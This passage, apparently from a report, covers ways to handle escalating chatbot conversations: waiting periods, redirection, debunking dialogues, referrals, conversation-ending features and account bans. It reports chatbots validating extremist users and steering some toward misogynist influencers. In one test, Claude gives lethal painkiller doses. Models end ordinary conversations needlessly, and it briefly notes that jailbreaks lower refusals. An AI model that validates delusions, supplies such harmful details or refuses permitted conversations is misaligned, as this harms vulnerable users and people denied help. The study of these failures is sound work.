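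States choose their own laws, so something else might have changed at the same time. As a check, Luca and colleagues used the federal Brady Act, which in 1994 imposed a temporary five-day wait on states that lacked one. They again found a fall in gun homicides. But Ludwig and Cook (2000) found no detectable effect of the same law on homicide, only fewer gun suicides among people aged 55 and over.

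Later work leaves the effect on homicide uncertain. Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018) found that purchase delays cut gun suicides by a few per cent, with no significant change in homicides. Koenig and Schindler studied the rush to buy guns that began in late 2012 and found that sales rose less in states with a delay, which suggests that some buyers who had to wait never went through with the purchase. Homicide rates in those states were also slightly lower over the same months.

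A waiting period can stop people whose suicidal intent lasts for hours or a few days, but others wait, collect the gun and use it. California makes gun buyers wait ten days, yet Studdert and colleagues (2020) found that new handgun owners there had the highest risk of suicide by gun immediately after they acquired the weapon.

Consumer law has a different kind of cooling-off period, in which the buyer commits first and has time to cancel afterwards. A US federal rule gives people three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales. The law professor Jeff Sovern (2014) surveyed sellers, who reported that very few customers used this kind of right. To cancel, the buyer has to remember the deadline and act before it passes, whereas a buyer who loses interest during a gun waiting period can simply not return to the shop.

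For a chatbot, this means pausing before the harmful step. If an angry user asks for help with a threatening email, a pause before the assistant drafts it would help more than letting the user recall the email the next day.

Online shoppers in the European Union have 14 days to withdraw from most purchases, and they routinely send back clothes, but they have learned something new by trying them on. A wait with no new information gives people much less reason to change their minds.

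A wait can also strengthen the urge to continue. In *Breaks in Play*, Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues (2016) had 141 university students play blackjack on a computer with no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. Those who had the eight-minute break reported the strongest craving to continue, perhaps because people want to finish what they have started and an interruption leaves them thinking about it. The study took place in a laboratory and most of the students presumably had no gambling problem, so the effect on heavy chatbot users could be larger or smaller. Still, the result is a reason to avoid making users watch a countdown until the chat reopens.

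### Why rage fades during a wait and a belief may not

An enforced wait works if the impulse fades faster than the wait lasts and nothing feeds it in the meantime. The arithmetic is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose the man has just learned that his colleague mocked him at a meeting, and his rage is 8 on a scale of 10. He will send a threatening message if it is still above 3. If his rage halves every ten minutes, the amount left after *t* minutes is:

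8 × (1/2)^(*t*/10)

His rage falls from 8 to 4 after ten minutes, when he would still send the message, and to 2 after twenty minutes, when he wouldn't. But if he rereads the chat at minute fifteen and his rage jumps back to 8, it is still 5.7 at minute twenty, and the twenty-minute wait doesn't stop him.

Experiments support both parts of this, though not the exact numbers. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers out of anger. Grimm and Mengel (2011) found in *Let me sleep on it* that people accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once, but 60–80% when they had to wait about ten minutes. The result may not be universal, since Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg (2001) found that an hour's wait made no difference in a similar game.

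In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002), 600 students received an insulting review of an essay. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, and others sat quietly for two minutes. Those who hit the bag ended up angrier and more aggressive than those who sat quietly. Typing out a grievance about a colleague to an agreeable assistant is similar in some ways to hitting the bag, but the assistant also joins in criticizing the colleague.

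After three weeks of believing in the secret group, the man feels calm when he thinks about it, and being calm doesn't make it seem less real. If his conviction halved every 60 days without reinforcement, a 24-hour break would lower it by about 1%. The drop may be even smaller, because he can go over the argument in his head or keep noticing things at work that seem to fit it.

Some painful beliefs loosen with time. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a trial of a chatbot that challenged people's beliefs about the end of a relationship. A week after a single session, they were less distressed than people who had only filled in questionnaires. Both groups were still improving at one month, but the difference between them had shrunk. Time evidently helps with heartbreak, and a conversation can speed up the recovery. Time may not help the man in the same way, because he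 thinks the plot against him is still going on, while a breakup is over.

A break can therefore help with an established belief mainly through what happens during it. In the earlier worked example, one friend's disagreement took the man from 54% to 10%. The break has to be long enough for him to reach that friend, and he needs some reason to do so.

### A break for each case

For sudden rage, a sensible starting point is a 20-minute break, twice the delay in Grimm and Mengel's experiment, to allow for people who calm down more slowly. The break should begin when the user asks for help with a hostile message or act, before the assistant provides any. A specific plan to hurt someone needs a stronger response than a pause.

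During the break, the software should save the user's draft but hide the conversation, so that they can't reread it and become angry again. It should show the time the chat will reopen, but not a countdown. Crisis help should stay available throughout. The pause should also cover the user's other chats, or they can start the same argument in a new one.

When he returns, he should see only his draft and a line such as "You wrote this 20 minutes ago." The buttons should be "Delete", "Edit" and "Keep", in that order. The assistant's last reply should stay hidden unless he asks for it, and the assistant should not open with a summary of what his colleague did. If he deletes the draft, the screen should offer to close the chat.

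This break takes up much more of people's time than a brief delay. If the 999 people wrongly flagged in the earlier calculation each lost 20 minutes, they would lose 333 hours in total. The break therefore needs a narrower trigger than a general detector of escalation.

For the man who has believed his theory for three weeks, the break from discussing it should last 24 hours, so that it includes a night's sleep and a time when other people are awake. He should still be able to use the assistant for anything else, such as a recipe or help with a spreadsheet, which makes a false alarm easier to tolerate and gives him less reason to move to another service.

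Before the break starts, the assistant should ask how sure he is, from 0 to 100, and give him a one-page note to take away. The note would state the claim in his own words and separate what he saw or heard himself from what the assistant suggested. A friend could read it in two minutes instead of working through three weeks of transcripts. The assistant should also explain on screen why the topic has closed and when it will reopen, because an unexplained silence would look like censorship to someone who already suspects a cover-up.

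When the man returns, he should see the note in a new chat without the assistant's earlier endorsements. Before it replies, the assistant should ask what he has learned since yesterday from any source other than an AI, and how sure he is now. His earlier number should appear only after he answers, so that he doesn't just repeat it.

He may well have spent the day on a forum full of people who agree with him, or talked to nobody. If he returns with the same number and nothing new, a second 24-hour break is unlikely to do more than the first.

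## Redirecting the conversation

To redirect a conversation, the assistant challenges the user itself or directs him to someone who can help, whereas a break leaves him to find someone who disagrees with him. Researchers know more about how redirection affects beliefs than about how slowing, capping or interrupting does, because they have had chatbots argue with thousands of people about conspiracy theories. They know much less about whether an assistant can change someone's beliefs this way after weeks of agreeing with him.

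### What chatbots do now

The audit by Dukić and colleagues, published in July 2026, tested how chatbots respond to users who voice extremist views. Two analysts posed as users and talked to ten systems: six general-purpose assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama), three companion chatbots (Character.AI, Replika and Nomi), and Arya, from Gab, a fringe social network that far-right extremists use.

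The conversations concerned antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. For each subject, the analysts played a user who was curious or aggrieved, one who already held extreme views, and one who wanted to act on them. They opened with two scripted messages, such as a question about why migrants "refuse to integrate", and then adapted a loose script to the replies. They held two ten-turn conversations with each system for every combination of subject and user, for a total of 180 conversations and about 1,800 replies. They sorted the replies by type and rated the risk of each from 1 (none) to 5 (critical).

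| Type of reply | What the chatbot does | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Active intervention with resources | Refutes the claim and adds detailed guidance or sources of support | 1.2 |
| Active intervention | Refutes the claim or sets a boundary, without detailed guidance | 1.4 |
| Disengagement | Refuses to continue with the topic | 1.6 |
| Rebuttal | Offers counterarguments or several views without taking a side | 1.8 |
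| Deflection | Stays vague or changes the subject | 1.9 |
| Uncritical validation | Accepts the user's framing | 2.6 |
| Active encouragement | Reinforces the extremist framing or urges further action | 4.2 |

About half the replies were active interventions, with or without resources. Deflections were sometimes absurd. For example, when an analyst wrote that Jews who stayed silent about the war in Gaza were complicit in crimes, Replika thanked the analyst for a pair of jeans.

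The ranking partly results from how responses were scored, so it may not show which way of redirecting someone works best. The guidelines for a score of 1 included explicitly rejecting the harmful premise, which is also more or less the definition of an active intervention.

Different systems also tended to give different types of reply. More than 70% of the replies from Claude, Grok and ChatGPT were interventions with resources, compared with 3% of those from companion chatbots. Deflection and disengagement came disproportionately from Llama and Replika. Part of the gap between 1.2 and 1.9 therefore reflects differences between systems such as ChatGPT and Replika. To separate the effect of the reply type from that of the system, researchers would need to have the same model answer the same message in both ways.

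Without Arya, which was high-risk from start to finish, the average risk rose from 1.6 on the first turn to 2.1 on the tenth. Claude's average did not change and ChatGPT's rose by 0.3, while Nomi's rose by 1.5. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* quotes a conversation in which Nomi made concessions over ten exchanges and then concluded, "I will no longer defend feminism." The analysts may have caused some of the rise, because they had instructions to press harder when a system validated harmful claims or reasoned inconsistently.

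Systems often followed a firm reply with uncritical validation. According to Dukić and colleagues, this happened after 27% of active interventions, 24% of interventions with resources and 38% of refusals to engage. They give these rates for all nine mainstream systems, but only about 20% of those systems' replies were validation, which is hard to reconcile with rates this high. The rates fit the three companion chatbots better, since about 37% of their replies validated the user. General-purpose assistants may therefore return to validation less often than these rates suggest.

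The replies also did not become firmer as the users came closer to acting. Average risk was 1.8 for the curious user, 1.6 for the committed one and 1.7 for the one who wanted to act. The share of interventions that included resources fell from 45% for the curious user to 36% for the one who wanted to act, who arguably needed them most.

Claude was the only audited system that consistently steered conversations away from extremism. It pointed out where a conversation was heading and suggested talking to trusted people. Tech and Social Cohesion points out that this does not show Claude can deradicalise anyone, because the audit rated replies and involved no real users. A real user might have responded to a reply that scored 1 by switching to Arya.

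### Chatbots that lowered conspiracy belief

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello and colleagues, challenged the view that facts can't persuade people who at some level want to believe a conspiracy theory. Participants described a theory they found convincing, gave their evidence and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then tried to change their minds by answering their particular reasons, and they rated their confidence again. Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the study involved 2,190 Americans. Those who had the persuasive conversation became about 20% less confident on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A fact-check of a sample of the chatbot's arguments found that 99% were true.

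In *Just the Facts* (November 2026), the same group tried to find out why this works by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The table shows how far average belief fell in the main versions.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard persuasive dialogue | 10.9 |
| Chatbot has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
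| Researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know that the chatbot will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot may not use facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Most of these groups had only about 130 people, too few to rule out modest differences between the first five versions, but removing the facts clearly weakened the effect. The chatbot without facts told more stories and appealed more to empathy, yet its effect was only about a third as large as the standard chatbot's.

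A second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, tested whether the chatbot could reduce belief without a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a dialogue, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the participant's reasons, and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated subject such as cats and dogs. Of the people who had leaned toward believing their theory, 23% leaned toward disbelieving it after the dialogue.

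The man who lost his promotion believes something close to the "Great Replacement", the conspiracy theory that a hidden group, often said to be Jews, is replacing white people through immigration. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, studied this and five other antisemitic theories with 1,224 participants who each endorsed at least one of the six. A dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13 points more than a chat about working from home did.

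Some participants had no dialogue and only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The dialogue lowered belief by nine points more than this statement did, so arguing against a belief seems to be much more effective than labeling it. The argument also has to fit the person, because 60% of the claims that participants made in support of the Great Replacement came up only once, and a stock rebuttal would have missed most of them.

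Rabb and colleagues estimated that roughly half the effect remained about a month later. Average belief had risen only from 67 to 70 among people who had the dialogue, but it had also fallen among those who hadn't, which narrowed the gap. The dialogue had less effect on people with the strongest antisemitic conspiracy beliefs. Still, among the 266 participants who viewed Jews unfavourably at the start, it raised favourability by about seven points compared with the unrelated chat, which suggests that correcting a false belief can reduce some of the hostility that goes with it.

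A chatbot can draw on the public histories of these theories, but it has much less to go on when a claim concerns one employer's promotions. The nearest comparison is *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, whose first experiment began three days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. The chatbot relied more on open questions and on how little anyone knew yet. Belief still fell by about seven points, roughly half as much as for the antisemitic theories. The dialogue also did better than a static list of the known facts.

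In the second experiment, after the assassination of Charlie Kirk in 2025, the dialogue did not change support for political violence, which averaged only about 12 out of 100 and so had little room to fall. The longer-term results were mixed. People who had discussed the Trump shooting with the chatbot were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt two months later would stay hidden. People who had discussed the Kirk shooting were no less likely than others to see a conspiracy behind a church attack some weeks later, although they scored slightly lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

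People don't seem to change their minds out of deference to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that talking to an AI reduced these beliefs even when people thought it was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed even though people can recognise them as AI. But suspicion of the source does matter. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people led to see the model as biased were less likely to call it persuasive and less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. A user who believes that powerful people control the technology companies already has that suspicion when the conversation starts.

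### Whether volunteers resemble users in a spiral

In some ways they do. Participants in *Just the Facts* rated their theories at about 81 out of 100 on average before the conversation. The effect held even among the most certain participants, and among those whose friends and family shared the belief. Those who called the theory very important to their worldview moved by eight points.

But these people had signed up for a paid online study, and most stayed to the end of a conversation that contradicted them. Allan Brooks had no such financial incentive to listen to objections. In the second experiment, about 5% dropped out of the full dialogue, compared with under 1% of those who received a single message. The researchers also screened out people whose writing was incoherent, which may have removed some with acute psychosis.

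The beliefs differ too. Many users in Moore and colleagues' logs thought they had made a scientific discovery or awakened a conscious machine. A person loses relatively little by giving up a theory about the Kennedy assassination, but Brooks had to accept that three weeks of work on saving the world had been for nothing.

The most important difference may be that the participants left after their conversation, while a user in a spiral can return the next day to an assistant that agrees with him. If one person's belief fell from 80.5% to 65.9%, as the average did in the second experiment, the whole dialogue would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.47. Each agreeing reply in the earlier worked example had a ratio of 1.5, so two of them would cancel the dialogue's effect.

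Brooks did accept a correction from Gemini, but he had gone to it for a second opinion, which suggests he already had doubts. Rabb and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot can't correct anyone who won't talk to it. They also warn that people may see the debunking as part of the conspiracy, and suggest telling them what the chatbot is trying to do. This should not make the dialogue much less effective, since it worked well on people who knew its purpose.

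### One message and two ways to answer it

Suppose the man writes: "That's three of us now who've lost out to people born abroad. You said yourself it looked coordinated. There's a group behind this and I'm going to find out who's in it."

A weak redirecting reply would be: "I understand how frustrating this must be. There are many views about hiring, and it's hard to know what goes on behind closed doors. It might help to talk to someone you trust."

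This reply is polite and might pass a quick safety check. But it includes no facts, and the phrase "behind closed doors" still allows for a plot. The phrase "many views" treats the secret group's existence as one reasonable opinion among several. The reply also ignores the man's reminder that the assistant supported his theory, so he still counts that earlier endorsement. It advises him to talk to someone without saying whom or what to ask.

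In a stronger reply, the assistant would say, "Losing that promotion hurt, and it's reasonable to want to know why it happened. But I was wrong to say it looked coordinated. You've told me about three decisions, and nothing you've described connects them. We don't know who else applied, or how many people born here were promoted over the same period. You could ask your manager for the reasons in writing, and an employment adviser could tell you whether the process was unfair. Before you look for any names, could you ask your friend who has worked with your colleague what they saw? What were you planning to do if you found some names?"

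In the stronger reply, the assistant accepts the man's disappointment but not his explanation for it. It plainly withdraws its earlier claim and says what evidence is missing. This is about the best an assistant can do without the employer's records, and it resembles what the chatbot did in the days after the Trump shooting. If the assistant claimed to know that the colleague deserved the job, it would be inventing a fact, and the man might notice.

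The reply also takes seriously that the employer may have treated him unfairly, because employers sometimes do. An adviser can investigate that without anyone having to believe in a secret group. The friend can supply information that neither the man nor the assistant has. The last question is there to find out whether he is moving toward harming someone. If he is, the conversation needs a firmer response than an argument about evidence.

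A reply this long might overwhelm someone at four in the morning. A designer could cut it to the retraction, the missing evidence and the friend, since the shorter conversations in *Just the Facts* worked at least as well as the standard ones.

### Getting an assistant to change course

An assistant can easily write the stronger reply if it sees the man's message without the earlier conversation. It is less likely to do so after an hour of endorsing his theory, because of the flywheel effect. Designers have tried three ways to overcome this.

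One approach is to measure the user's state and tell the model. *AI Psychosis* tested this with simulated users. The researchers selected 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in Reddit forums about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences, and had a language model imitate each person based on five of their posts. These simulated users then talked to GPT-5 and two smaller models for 34 turns. A classifier scored every message from 0 to 1 for how closely its language resembled posts from those forums.

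The score normally rose by about 0.02 per turn. In the intervention, the researchers gave the assistant the user's latest score before each reply and told it to respond accordingly, without explaining what an appropriate response would be. The score then fell by almost 0.02 per turn, and the results were similar for all three models.

One simulated user claimed that a website's moderators were secretly talking about them. Without the score, the assistant said this sounded alarming and asked about other signs that the moderators were watching. With the score, it said it could not confirm what the moderators intended and offered to explain how moderation usually works, help with an appeal or find support. The second reply is clearly safer, but it only offers to explain the facts, and the belief-change experiments suggest that facts produce most of the change in belief.

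These results measure language, so a falling score doesn't mean that anyone believes less. Because the researchers trained the classifier on posts from particular forums, its scores may partly reflect the topic. If the assistant steers a paranoid user toward the appeals procedure, the score could drop while the suspicion remains. A language model playing a user may also follow a change of subject more readily than a person with a real grievance would. The method is cheap because it needs no retraining, but it requires a company to estimate a user's mental state at every turn. Using the method for hateful ideology would require a different score.

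Another approach is to insert a reminder into the model's context. A model's basic instructions come at the start of a chat, and their influence can weaken as the chat grows. In 2025, Anthropic began adding instructions to users' messages in long conversations with Claude, directing it to avoid flattery, watch for signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality, and express any concern openly.

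Many users complained on forums that Claude had turned cold halfway through an ordinary project, or had begun to question their mental health for no good reason. Such complaints are to be expected when length triggers the reminder, because most long conversations are harmless. A better trigger would be a run of endorsements by the assistant. The wording could also focus on the claim, for example by instructing the model to reassess it and correct its own earlier mistakes. If a novelist set off that reminder by accident, the model would read their work slightly more critically but would not mention psychosis.

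Switching models is the more drastic option. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive or emotional messages to a more cautious model than the one the user had chosen. It switched models one message at a time, and ChatGPT identified the model only if the user asked. Subscribers who preferred the older GPT-4o complained angrily that they were paying for one model and silently getting another, and that OpenAI was treating adults like children.

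We can't tell from the complaints how many people minded the switch or whether it helped anyone. But switching models secretly is particularly bad for users in a spiral, since someone who believes the chatbot is a conscious friend may take a sudden change in how it talks as proof that the company has silenced it. It would be safer to tell users briefly that a different model is answering and why.

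Switching models also leaves the old endorsements in the transcript. A new model that reads the full transcript may continue the delusion, as the *DelusionEval* results for GPT-5.4 suggest. Switching should work better with the partial reset described earlier, which would remove those endorsements. No one appears to have tested the combination on people.

### Handing the user to other people

An assistant can't find out what happened at the man's workplace or visit him, but AI companies already refer some users to people who can help. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* describes ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup that does this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When a company's software detects signs of a crisis, it passes the user to ThroughLine, which finds a suitable service nearby from a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. ThroughLine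 covers problems such as self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders.

In April 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge school shooting put OpenAI under political pressure, ThroughLine said it wanted to cover violent extremism as well. It was discussing the plan with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism that began after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. Elliot Taylor, ThroughLine's founder, expected the service to combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to human services. The technology was in testing and had no release date. Taylor had not decided whether the service would alert the authorities, and said the risk of provoking the user would have to be considered in any follow-up.

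Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that success may depend on follow-up and on the quality of the services people are referred to. That could be a serious obstacle, since a town with a suicide helpline may have no one who works with extremists. *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026) found that practitioners in preventing and countering violent extremism (P/CVE) lack shared standards for when to step in or refer someone. The practitioners in Blasiak's workshops agreed that chatbots should help people form relationships with human workers, not replace those workers. They warned that one badly timed message could permanently put someone off seeking help.

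Search engines and social media sites have tried a simpler form of referral, showing people who look for extremist material adverts that link to opposing arguments or support services. Some later programmes offer counselling or help with finding work. According to VOX-Pol's *Where next for online P/CVE?* (2026), many early campaigns measured success mainly by advertising figures, such as how many people saw or clicked a link.

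Those figures are weak evidence of what people believe. Suppose 50,000 people search for an extremist slogan and see an advert, and 1,000 of them click. The campaign can report a 2% click rate, but the 1,000 may include students, journalists and committed believers who came to mock, and no one knows what any of them thought a week later. Blasiak notes that most online interventions are a single contact like this, without the continuing relationship that tends to help people change.

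Unlike an advert, a chatbot already has the user's attention and can roughly identify the problem from the conversation, so it can suggest a service that fits. For the man, that might first be an employment adviser. If the assistant opened with a deradicalisation programme, he could reasonably take it as an accusation, and so could the roughly sixteen people wrongly flagged for each one rightly flagged. The assistant could also help him write his first message to the service, using the one-page note from the 24-hour break. A company should then count how many people speak to the service and go back to it, since clicks on a helpline link have the same weakness as clicks on an advert.

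Chatbots can also refer users to the wrong people. In some of the misogyny conversations audited by Dukić and colleagues, mainstream chatbots pointed users toward Men Going Their Own Way, a movement of men who avoid relationships with women, and toward influencers such as Andrew Tate. Such replies spare users the effort of finding like-minded people.

Sometimes the best person to help is someone the user already knows. In 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring ways for ChatGPT users to message a saved contact with one click, using suggested wording. It was also considering letting the chatbot alert that contact itself in severe cases, if the user had agreed in advance. The one-click message suits most escalating conversations, because the user decides whether to send it and a false alarm does almost no harm. An automatic alert comes closer to restoring the consequences a community used to impose,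 but it reveals a private conversation to someone whose opinion matters to the user.

Under the parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025, a small team already reviews chats that its software flags and can notify the parents of a teenager who seems to be in acute distress. The company designed this mainly for self-harm, where almost any parent would want to help. Extremism is harder, because a teenager may have learned the ideology at home. The man's choice of contact could fail in the same way. If he named the friend who agreed that the firm had treated him badly, an alert might bring him another supporter, and the friend who had worked with the colleague would hear nothing.

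## Ending the conversation

When redirection fails, an assistant can close the chat so that the user can't send another message in it. Companies seldom use this measure. The best-documented version is in Claude, and Anthropic built it mainly to protect the model.

### Claude's conversation-ending feature

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (15 August 2025) announced that the two models could end conversations in the company's consumer chat apps. Claude may do this when a user persists with harmful requests or abuse, several attempts at redirection have failed, and no hope of a productive exchange remains. It may also end a chat when the user explicitly asks it to. Anthropic instructs Claude not to use the ability when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

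*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes further instructions that Claude Opus 4 receives. The model must give an explicit warning before ending a conversation. If the user asked it to end the conversation, it must also check that they understand this is permanent.

The user can't send new messages in the closed chat but can start another immediately, and their other chats stay open. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic kept this option so that users wouldn't lose long conversations that mattered to them. But it would also let someone in a delusional spiral rewrite the message that triggered the ending and continue, with the assistant's earlier endorsements still in the context.

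Anthropic introduced the feature mainly because it was uncertain whether Claude has interests that deserve moral consideration. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, showed what the company called "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. The feature could achieve its main purpose without helping any users. Anthropic mentions a broader relevance to safeguards but reports no test of how ending a chat affects users, so the feature is weak evidence about whether doing so protects them.

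The feature's rules also suit escalating conversations poorly. A user in a spiral may be friendly and ask for nothing forbidden, which gives Claude no reason to end the chat. If the man were about to attack the people he suspects, Claude's instructions would be to keep talking. That exclusion is sensible because ending the chat would lose a chance to calm him or get him help, but the feature is therefore not designed for the most dangerous conversations.

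Other Claude models have since gained the ability. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, that "some Claude models" can end conversations with abusive users on claude.ai, the company's chat service. *Fable and Mythos*, a commentary on Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Mythos 5, notes that this model can too. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, an earlier commentary, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 so far had the ability only in chat, and that the only concern it raised in automated welfare interviews was that it wanted the ability everywhere it is used.

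In its announcement, Anthropic predicted that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature, but gave no figures for how often Claude uses it. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a reporter's attempt to provoke Claude into ending a conversation, but Claude kept chatting.

*AI Can Hang Up Now It Still Takes the Abuse* describes a small independent test that gives some idea of when Claude ends a conversation. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a simulated version of the ending tool. Scripted users each sent five to eight messages, whatever Claude replied. The paper also reports that the feature has reached Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

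| What the scripted user did | Conversations Claude ended |
|---|---|
| Asked Claude to end the chat | 12 of 12 |
| Kept pressing for harmful material | 8 of 16 |
| Sent pointless messages in a loop | 2 of 8 |
| Was rude while working on a task | 2 of 12 |
| Insulted Claude with growing hostility | 0 of 16 |
| Expressed distress and begged Claude not to leave | 0 of 8 |

Claude followed the rule against ending conversations with people in distress every time, although eight conversations are too few to rule out occasional failures. It also never ended a conversation because of abuse, which is odd because Anthropic gave models this ability partly to spare them from abuse.

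In one conversation about extremism, a user who claimed to be a journalist demanded the exact phrases that recruiters use to draw teenagers into violent movements. Claude gave a general overview, repeatedly refused to write a script, and then ended the conversation. In another, a user who claimed to be a medical student asked for the lethal doses of common painkillers. Claude supplied a table of them several times and never ended the conversation, apparently because it judged the request acceptable. An assistant that has spent an hour endorsing a conspiracy theory has made a similar misjudgement, so it is unlikely to end the conversation on its own.

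When users insulted Claude, its replies were about half a point more appeasing on a five-point scale if it had a tool to end the conversation than if it didn't. The groups were small and the same model wrote and scored the replies, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### When models leave of their own accord

Microsoft's Bing chatbot had strict turn limits, and Ensign and colleagues explain that it also ended conversations when an automated classifier fired. A purported copy of its instructions also required it to stop responding and end the conversation if there was any confrontation, stress or tension with the user. People complained that Bing ended conversations too often, and Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial output. Ending conversations in response to stress is a poor way to protect users, since it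 would cut off many of the people who most need a reply.

Ensign and colleagues also tested when models leave conversations if they have the option. They had three openly available models write a new reply to each user message in real conversations between people and chatbots. In one version of the test, the model could leave by using a tool. In another, it could use a code word, and in a third, the researchers interrupted to ask it whether to continue.

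The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method. Some of these exits were mistakes. For example, when a user had been asking for sentences to be rephrased, the model sometimes treated the researchers' question as another sentence to rephrase. Models also left more readily when another model had written the earlier replies. After adjusting for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimated the real range at 0.06% to 7%, or from about one conversation in 1,700 to one in 14. The higher rate would make an assistant very frustrating to use.

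Many exits followed abuse or harmful requests, but some had nothing to do with either. Models left when a user correctly pointed out a mistake, typed in capital letters, raised a mental health concern or complained of writer's block. They also left conversations about ordinary bodily functions, and Ensign and colleagues worry that this could make people ashamed of those functions.

Models also sometimes ended conversations when users attributed human emotions to them or offered to rescue them from their developers. Both could easily happen in a delusional spiral. A person who believes that a chatbot is conscious might offer to save it, and the chatbot might then end the conversation.

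The list of triggers does not include a long, pleasant conversation in which the user and the model agree on something false. Designers who want to end spirals would have to supply their own trigger, such as several endorsements in a row, and have separate software apply it.

Letting models end a conversation could still help when other safeguards fail. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, made models refuse less often but leave more often. In up to about a third of the test cases, a jailbroken model left without having refused the request. But these tests used very short conversations, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do after weeks with the same user.

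### The argument over hanging up

In *Why AI should be able to “hang up” on you*, published by MIT Technology Review in October 2025, James O'Donnell argued that chatbots should sometimes end conversations for the user's sake. A chatbot that never stops can keep reinforcing a delusion or an unhealthy attachment, and a user can ignore its suggestions to seek help.

Ending a conversation has one clear advantage over redirection because the assistant doesn't have to argue well. In the audit by Dukić and colleagues, chatbots that refused to engage with an extremist claim often validated the user on the next turn, which they can't do once the chat is closed. But like a cap, ending the chat doesn't make the user any less convinced, and they can start again in a new one.

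The most serious objection is that suddenly stopping the conversation can be dangerous for people who have come to depend on the chatbot, as Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, told O'Donnell. Someone who has told only the chatbot about his fears could be left with nobody to talk to at four in the morning. OpenAI told O'Donnell it had heard from experts that continued dialogue might be better than cutting people off.

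That advice is persuasive if the assistant is responding well, as the chatbots in the debunking experiments did. But an assistant that has spent weeks endorsing a delusion may be unable to disagree with it. In that case, the company can close the chat and continue in a new one that doesn't contain the old endorsements.

Like other interruptions, ending the conversation can seem to the man to confirm a cover-up. It can also send him to a service such as Gab's Arya, where he would get more encouragement than before.

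A warning would make the ending less of a shock. The user could change the subject, save what he needs or ask why the chat is about to close. But users may learn to avoid the trigger without changing anything else, which Ensign and colleagues list among the risks of letting models leave conversations. The man, for example, might write "they" instead of "the group".

An assistant can also end conversations temporarily. Auren, a paid app built on Claude to support personal growth, lets the model choose how long to block a user. Repeated or very serious misconduct brings longer blocks, and permanent ones tend to follow only abuse or serious violations of the terms of service. A block with a known end is easier for a dependent user to bear than a permanent loss. But Auren's blocks apply to all of a user's chats, so a blocked user can't ask the assistant for help with anything else. Ensign and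 colleagues suggest a milder version, in which the chat stays open but the model doesn't have to answer until the user calms down or changes the subject.

For a user who is dependent or in danger, the best reply to Pistilli's objection is to bring in a person before the chat closes, so that the user still has someone to talk to. This is also the most expensive option, because a trained person has to be available when the chat ends, and many of these conversations happen at night.

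### Account bans and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A company can also ban a user's account, which ends their access to every chat. OpenAI banned the account of a ChatGPT user who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

OpenAI's automated system detected the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025. Staff reviewed the account and shut it down, but the company did not inform the police. OpenAI told BetaKit that the user had misused its models "in furtherance of violent activities" (*OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). On 10 February 2026, about eight months after the ban, the 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*).

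Accounts of OpenAI's decision not to call the police differ in emphasis. On 26 February Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that it had considered a referral but had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for one. Two days earlier, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, had told the government that OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations several times and that employees debated whether to contact the police. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, write that the company's safety team recommended doing so, which O'Leary's letter does not mention.

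The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

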